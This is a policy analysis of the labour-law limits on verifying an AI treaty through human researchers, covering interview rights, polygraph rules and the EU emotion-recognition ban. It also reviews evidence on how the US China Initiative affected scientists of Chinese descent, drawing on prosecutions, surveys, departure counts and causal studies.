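Leura Collins worked at a lunch counter in a Texas store owned by J. Weingarten. Her employer questioned her after a report that she had paid $1 for a box of chicken that cost $2.98. She asked several times for a union representative, and the manager refused. She had in fact put a dollar's worth of chicken in a large box because the store had run out of small ones.

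In *NLRB v. J. Weingarten* (1975), the Supreme Court held that employees may insist on a union representative at an interview they reasonably believe could lead to discipline. The employer can then admit the representative, or cancel the interview and decide without the employee's account.

The right to have a representative present at an investigatory interview would help few AI researchers. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces it, held in 2004 that the right does not cover workplaces without a union, and most frontier AI companies have none. The right also applies only to interviews by the employer or its agents, so inspectors from another government would probably not have to admit a representative.

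Where a union does exist, an ordinary verification interview might qualify if the company sent a manager and planned to use the answers to decide whether to discipline someone. In Britain, employees can bring a colleague or union official to a disciplinary hearing even if the employer does not recognize a union, but this right does not normally cover a meeting that only gathers facts. A German works council could negotiate wider rights for researchers to bring someone to interviews, as long as statute left the employer some choice.

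### Polygraphs and other lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers in the United States from requiring or suggesting a lie detector test, or using the results of one. If a treaty inspector tested an engineer and sent the result to her company, the company could not normally use it to decide whether to keep employing her.

A company can ask an employee to take a polygraph while investigating a specific loss to its business, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the property, and the company must reasonably suspect her and explain why in writing before the test. The company cannot dismiss her merely for refusing. An AI company could use this exemption if someone had copied its model weights. The exemption would be hard to use against an engineer suspected of carrying out banned research for the company, because the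 company would not have lost anything.

The security exemptions are wider, but they mostly help the government. The one for defense contractors covers counterintelligence tests of "any employee of any contractor" of the Defense Department. The Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The exemption's wording is not limited to people working on such a contract, so it could cover an engineer who has never worked on a military project. Checking whether an American company is obeying an AI treaty is not counterintelligence, because it is not a search for foreign spies, so Congress would probably have to add an exemption for it.

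The act also covers voice stress analyzers and similar devices used to judge honesty, but its exemption for investigating a business loss applies only to polygraphs. If the lie detection research Scher proposes produced an AI system that analyzed speech and facial expressions, a private company would have less freedom to use it than to use a polygraph. In the EU, the AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from employees' faces or voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A lie detector that measured fear or stress would probably fall under that ban.

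## Effects on research and recruitment after the China Initiative

Even when courts allow a government to question or track researchers, the country can lose the expertise it was trying to protect if enough of them move abroad, avoid certain projects or never apply. The most closely studied example is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to stop Chinese economic espionage. It became best known for prosecutions of professors over grant paperwork.

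### Espionage cases and paperwork cases

The department was responding to real espionage. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, invited a GE Aviation engineer to lecture at a university in China and then tried to get jet engine secrets from him. A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, the speech announcing the end of the program, Olsen (2022) described Chinese agents stealing everything from semiconductor technology to seeds developed for pharmaceutical use. AI companies are now a target too. According to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

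Prosecutors indicted nearly two dozen academics, the overwhelming majority for errors on government forms or alleged false statements to investigators, according to Law360's *'Overheated'*. They typically accused a professor of failing to tell a federal funding agency about a post or a part-time job in China.

*MIT Technology Review* counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases by December 2021, and about three-quarters of the cases had not led to a conviction, The Daily Northwestern (2025) reported. Not all of these were failed prosecutions, because some cases were still pending and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts. But the Justice Department also had limited success against its main target, economic espionage and trade-secret theft. By September 2021 it had won four convictions or guilty pleas in 16 such prosecutions, according to the Los Angeles Times'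 *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021).

APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* lists 24 academics and government scientists, nine of whom had been acquitted or had their cases dismissed by late 2021. One of the nine was Anming Hu, a nanotechnology specialist at the University of Tennessee. According to Axios' *Chinese researcher accused of spying under China Initiative acquitted of charges* (2021), the FBI spied on him and his family for nearly two years and told his bosses that he had ties to the Chinese military. Agents could not confirm that he had spied, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for allegedly hiding part-time work for a Chinese university. The jury could not agree, and a judge then acquitted him.

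Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), of leaving Chinese affiliations out of a grant application to the Energy Department. They dropped the case a year later (National Academies, *Gang Chen*, 2022). By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a study of the China Initiative's effects on scientists.

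The case against Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, lasted even longer. After his arrest in 2019, a jury found him guilty of fraud and of making a false statement. The judge threw out the fraud convictions because Tao had not schemed to deprive anyone of anything (Thomas 2022, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*). In July 2024 an appeals court voided the last conviction because prosecutors had not shown that his omission mattered to the agencies (ABC News, *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher*).

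Some academics were guilty. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying to federal investigators about his ties to China and of not reporting income from a Chinese university (Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022)). He has since taken a post in Shenzhen. The Justice Department also argued that professors who hide such work exploit their employers and funding agencies, as Thomas notes in an earlier article. That complaint is fair when a professor conceals a second salary, but it is a poor reason to treat a badly completed form as a national security case.

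### Why the department ended it, and whether it is back

Olsen, who headed the department's National Security Division, maintained that genuine security concerns had driven its actions, but concluded that grouping the cases under a "China" label had helped create the impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Scientists had also told the department that the grant cases were creating a chilling atmosphere. He worried that the loss of trust would alienate the communities the Chinese government targets.

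The department replaced the program with a broader strategy covering several hostile countries. Olsen's division would supervise academic cases and weigh the evidence of intent, whether the omission was material, and any link to national or economic security. If scientists voluntarily corrected earlier omissions and settled the matter with the funding agency, that would count against prosecuting them.

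Some members of Congress want to revive the China Initiative. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package accompanied by a report with an instruction for the Justice Department to restore the program's policies. Lawmakers removed the instruction before final passage in January 2026, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. Chu and Hirono noted in a letter opposing the instruction that similar attempts had failed in each of the two previous fiscal years.

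A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), is still before Congress. It would create a "CCP Initiative," named after the Chinese Communist Party, with its own resources for six years. The bill calls for a strategy against "nontraditional collectors," including researchers in laboratories and universities. The definition covers anyone outside the intelligence profession who collects sensitive technology "for the benefit of" a foreign government, so it could include an engineer at an AI company.

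The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 1468, Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) that the bill would cost less than $500,000 through 2031, mostly for reports, because the department already works on these threats. If that is right, the bill would mainly restore a label, which Olsen had considered a large part of the harm.

Investigations of researchers linked to China may have returned without the China Initiative. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a defense lawyer and former federal prosecutor, described a "large uptick" in such investigations, most of which had not led to charges (Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Fisher hears mainly from people in legal trouble, and investigations without charges rarely appear in public records, so outsiders cannot easily check his claim, and researchers who hear about such cases cannot judge how common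 they are.

### What scientists said in surveys

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's case. Their main results were these:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher in the US | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
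| Have thought about leaving the US | 61% |
| Have considered avoiding federal grants (among those who had ever won one) | 45% |
| Afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Feel unwelcome in the US | 35% |

The 72% combines 51% who felt unsafe with 21% who were unsure, so 51% is the better figure to quote. The 61% includes everyone who had thought about moving abroad, and Asian and non-Asian destinations were about equally popular. Even so, 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

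Engineers and computer scientists had about twice the odds of being afraid to do research as mathematicians and physical scientists of similar rank and background. Scientists who were afraid to do research had about four times the odds of wanting to avoid federal grants as those who were not, after adjustment for rank, field, region and other feelings about the climate. But people reported both in the same questionnaire, so the correlation cannot show that one caused the other.

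The survey probably exaggerates the problem, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Chinese American professional associations sent the invitation to their members, the response rate is unknown, and people affected by the Initiative had more reason to answer. Respondents could also guess what answers the organizers wanted. Compared with a similar group in census data, the sample had almost twice the share of engineers and computer scientists (35% against 18%) and half the share of people aged 40 or under. Xie and colleagues consider the sample adequate overall, which seems generous because engineers and senior faculty were among the most fearful.

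Researchers at the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, used a better design in the summer of 2021. They invited every scientist with a Chinese surname at 83 universities and a random sample of the others, and received 1,949 responses. Science (2021) compared the two groups:

- 50.7% of the Chinese scientists feared US government surveillance, against 11.7% of the rest.
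- 23.8% had canceled plans to collaborate with China, against 5.8%.
- 5.7% fully supported the FBI's investigations, against 22.2%.

Both groups worked at the same universities during the same pandemic, so general gloom about academic life cannot explain the gap between them. But only 6.8% of those invited replied, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to reply if they had Chinese names. A smaller poll at the University of Michigan also found widespread fear. Xie and colleagues find the agreement between surveys reassuring, but three surveys that attract the same kind of respondent will agree even if they are all wrong.

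The Michigan poll is more useful for its factual question about investigations. Nearly a fifth of its 123 respondents had faced one connected to research collaborations in China. University officers had contacted them in 15 cases and federal agents in nine. Much of the pressure therefore came through the employer, as it would if a government asked AI companies to monitor their own staff.

### Counting the scientists who left

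Xie and colleagues also tracked scientists with Chinese surnames whose first papers listed an American institution. They counted a scientist as having left when later papers listed an institution in China and none in the United States. The growth rates below are calculated from their yearly counts.

| Field | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | Growth per year, 2010–2018 | Growth per year, 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
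| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | 12% | 15% |
| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 416 | 639 | 14% | 15% |
| Life science | 131 | 393 | 478 | 15% | 7% |
| Social sciences | 13 | 57 | 75 | 20% | 10% |
| **Total** | **370** | **1,062** | **1,490** | **14%** | **12%** |

Xie and colleagues write that departures rose faster after 2018 in every field except life science. The annual increase in total departures did grow, from about 87 to about 143, but the percentage growth rate fell slightly after the Initiative began. That comparison depends on the starting year, because growth between 2014 and 2018 was only 11% a year. Either way, the total shows no clear break in 2018. The slowdown in life science is especially hard to reconcile with the theory of an exodus, because health researchers had faced some of the heaviest scrutiny.

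The method also dates moves imprecisely. A paper can appear a year or more after its author changes jobs, so some departures recorded in 2019 began before the Initiative. Some recorded departures may not have been moves. A professor who had worked mainly in Beijing since 2015 but kept an American title would count as leaving in 2020 if she dropped the title that year. Scientists had good reason to drop double affiliations once prosecutors took an interest in them, and the number of such affiliations fell sharply. The data for the last year are the least reliable, because someone who seemed to have left in 2021 might have published from an American university again in 2022.

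The pandemic could have lowered the number of departures by delaying moves in 2020, or raised it by making life in the United States less pleasant. Respondents attributed feeling unsafe to anti-Asian hate and violence (65%) almost as often as to government investigations (67%). China had also been raising research budgets and salaries for years, which helps explain why departures nearly tripled before the Initiative existed. The number of Chinese graduates working in the United States was growing too, so more would have left each year even if the share leaving had stayed the same.

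The version of the study published in 2023 counted moves to all countries. These moves rose nearly threefold, from 900 in 2010 to over 2,600 in 2021, according to NextShark's *Trump's China Initiative could soon make a comeback*. In the earlier version, moves to China alone rose fourfold. If the two counts are comparable, China's growing appeal probably explains part of the difference.

### Studies that try to isolate the cause

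The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran its own inquiries alongside the China Initiative. Starting in 2018, it wrote to universities about grant holders it suspected of hiding foreign ties. By 2023 it had named 246 scientists in these letters, and 103 of them had lost their jobs, more than four times the number of academics the Justice Department indicted.

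*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these inquiries affected scientists who were not under investigation. The study followed more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had collaborated with scientists in China to those who had collaborated with scientists in other foreign countries. After the inquiries began, the output of those with collaborators in China fell relative to the other group, especially when the study accounted for the papers' influence. The decline was larger in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on collaboration with China.

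This is much better evidence than a survey because it measures work rather than feelings and does not depend on who chooses to answer. Comparing two groups with foreign collaborators controls for most of what affected international science in general, including much of the pandemic, but not for everything specific to China, such as its unusually long border closure or the trade war. The stronger effect in fields dependent on NIH money still suggests that the inquiries were at least part of the cause.

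In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used scientists' résumés and publications to study recruitment. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral program, relative to the change among other students. By the same comparison, those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Flynn and colleagues also estimate that anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%.

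Neither the pandemic nor Chinese job offers explains these results well. The recruitment figures end in 2019, before the pandemic, and the missing students became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries. Visa policy remains a plausible explanation, since in 2018 the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students in high-technology fields to one-year visas. Flynn and colleagues studied US–China tensions as a whole, so a government cannot tell from their figures how much of the loss came from prosecutions.

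The two studies together suggest that a chilling effect among scientists of Chinese descent is very likely, though it was probably moderate. Many more people considered leaving than left. The earliest and perhaps largest loss was of students who never came, and counts of departures don't include them.

### Foreign researchers in American AI

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. That figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied overseas, so it does not show how many people a rule on "foreign persons" would cover.

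The think tank MacroPolo used a narrower measure in its Global AI Talent Tracker. It sampled authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and recorded where they earned their first degrees. Among top authors working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States, compared with 27% and 31% three years earlier. In the tracker, China's share of leading researchers worldwide was 47%, but Just Security gives it as 38%, which is the share for American institutions alone.

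The Chinese-educated share of top AI researchers in the United States thus rose during the China Initiative. That is evidence against a mass departure from the field, although many of these researchers had probably started their American doctorates before 2018. Over the same three years, the share of all top researchers who worked in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while China's share rose from 11% to 28% as more of the researchers trained in China stayed there.

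Later data also show that most leading Chinese AI researchers already in the United States stayed. In late 2025, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace checked on 100 who had worked at American universities or companies in 2019. Eighty-seven were still doing research in the United States, an average loss of just over 2% a year. The sample was small and covered only people already settled in the country, so the findings can't be applied to students choosing where to begin.

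Individual departures can still matter. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed an AI center at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and now leads an AI institute at Peking University. An article thanking Donald Trump for sending him home circulated widely on Chinese social media, while the Chinese AI researchers who stayed attracted less attention.

The effect of more recent policies is much harder to measure. Frontier AI companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff, and they have become secretive about their methods, so a researcher who stops publishing may have left the country or joined OpenAI. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, too short to show up in annual hiring data. Even a large drop in foreign applicants would be hard to attribute to the order, because the government had introduced a $100,000 fee for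 many new skilled-worker visas in September 2025. China's travel controls also now give Chinese engineers in California a reason not to return to China.

### What this implies for rules that cover everyone

A treaty that monitored all AI researchers should cause less of the fear that the surveys recorded, because its rules would not single out one ethnic group, but enforcement easily could if inspectors began with engineers who had relatives in China. The disclosure rules behind the China Initiative also applied to everyone. An American-born chemist who failed to report a post in France had broken the same rule as a colleague who failed to report one in Wuhan, but had much less reason to expect an FBI investigation.

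Among the scientists who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% worried that collaborating with Chinese researchers would put them under suspicion. A personnel declaration backed by criminal penalties would give engineers of every nationality the same fear of liability, though they would probably feel it less strongly than scientists who had watched colleagues go on trial.

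These findings don't support a numerical forecast for AI companies, such as a 16% fall in applications. Professors risked losing grants and academic posts, whereas AI engineers risk losing some of the highest salaries in any profession, which might make them either more tolerant of monitoring or more afraid of a false accusation. Anthrax research attracted new authors under a register that covered everyone, but federal funding for it had also surged.

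The losses would also depend on where people could go. Chinese students who avoided the United States could study in Canada or Britain. If most countries with large AI industries joined the same treaty, AI researchers would have few alternatives, and the losses would come mainly from people choosing other work. Under a ban on AI research, those losses would be hard to separate from the ban's own effect on jobs.

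A government could reduce the risk by adapting Olsen's rules from 2022. Researchers could correct their entries without penalty, and prosecutors would have to show that an omission was deliberate and that it mattered. The government could also publish how many people it had investigated, by nationality and outcome, including those it never charged. It should survey AI staff before monitoring begins and again a year later. The surveys of 2021 and 2022 had no earlier answers to compare with, so researchers still disagree about how much of the fear the China Initiative caused.
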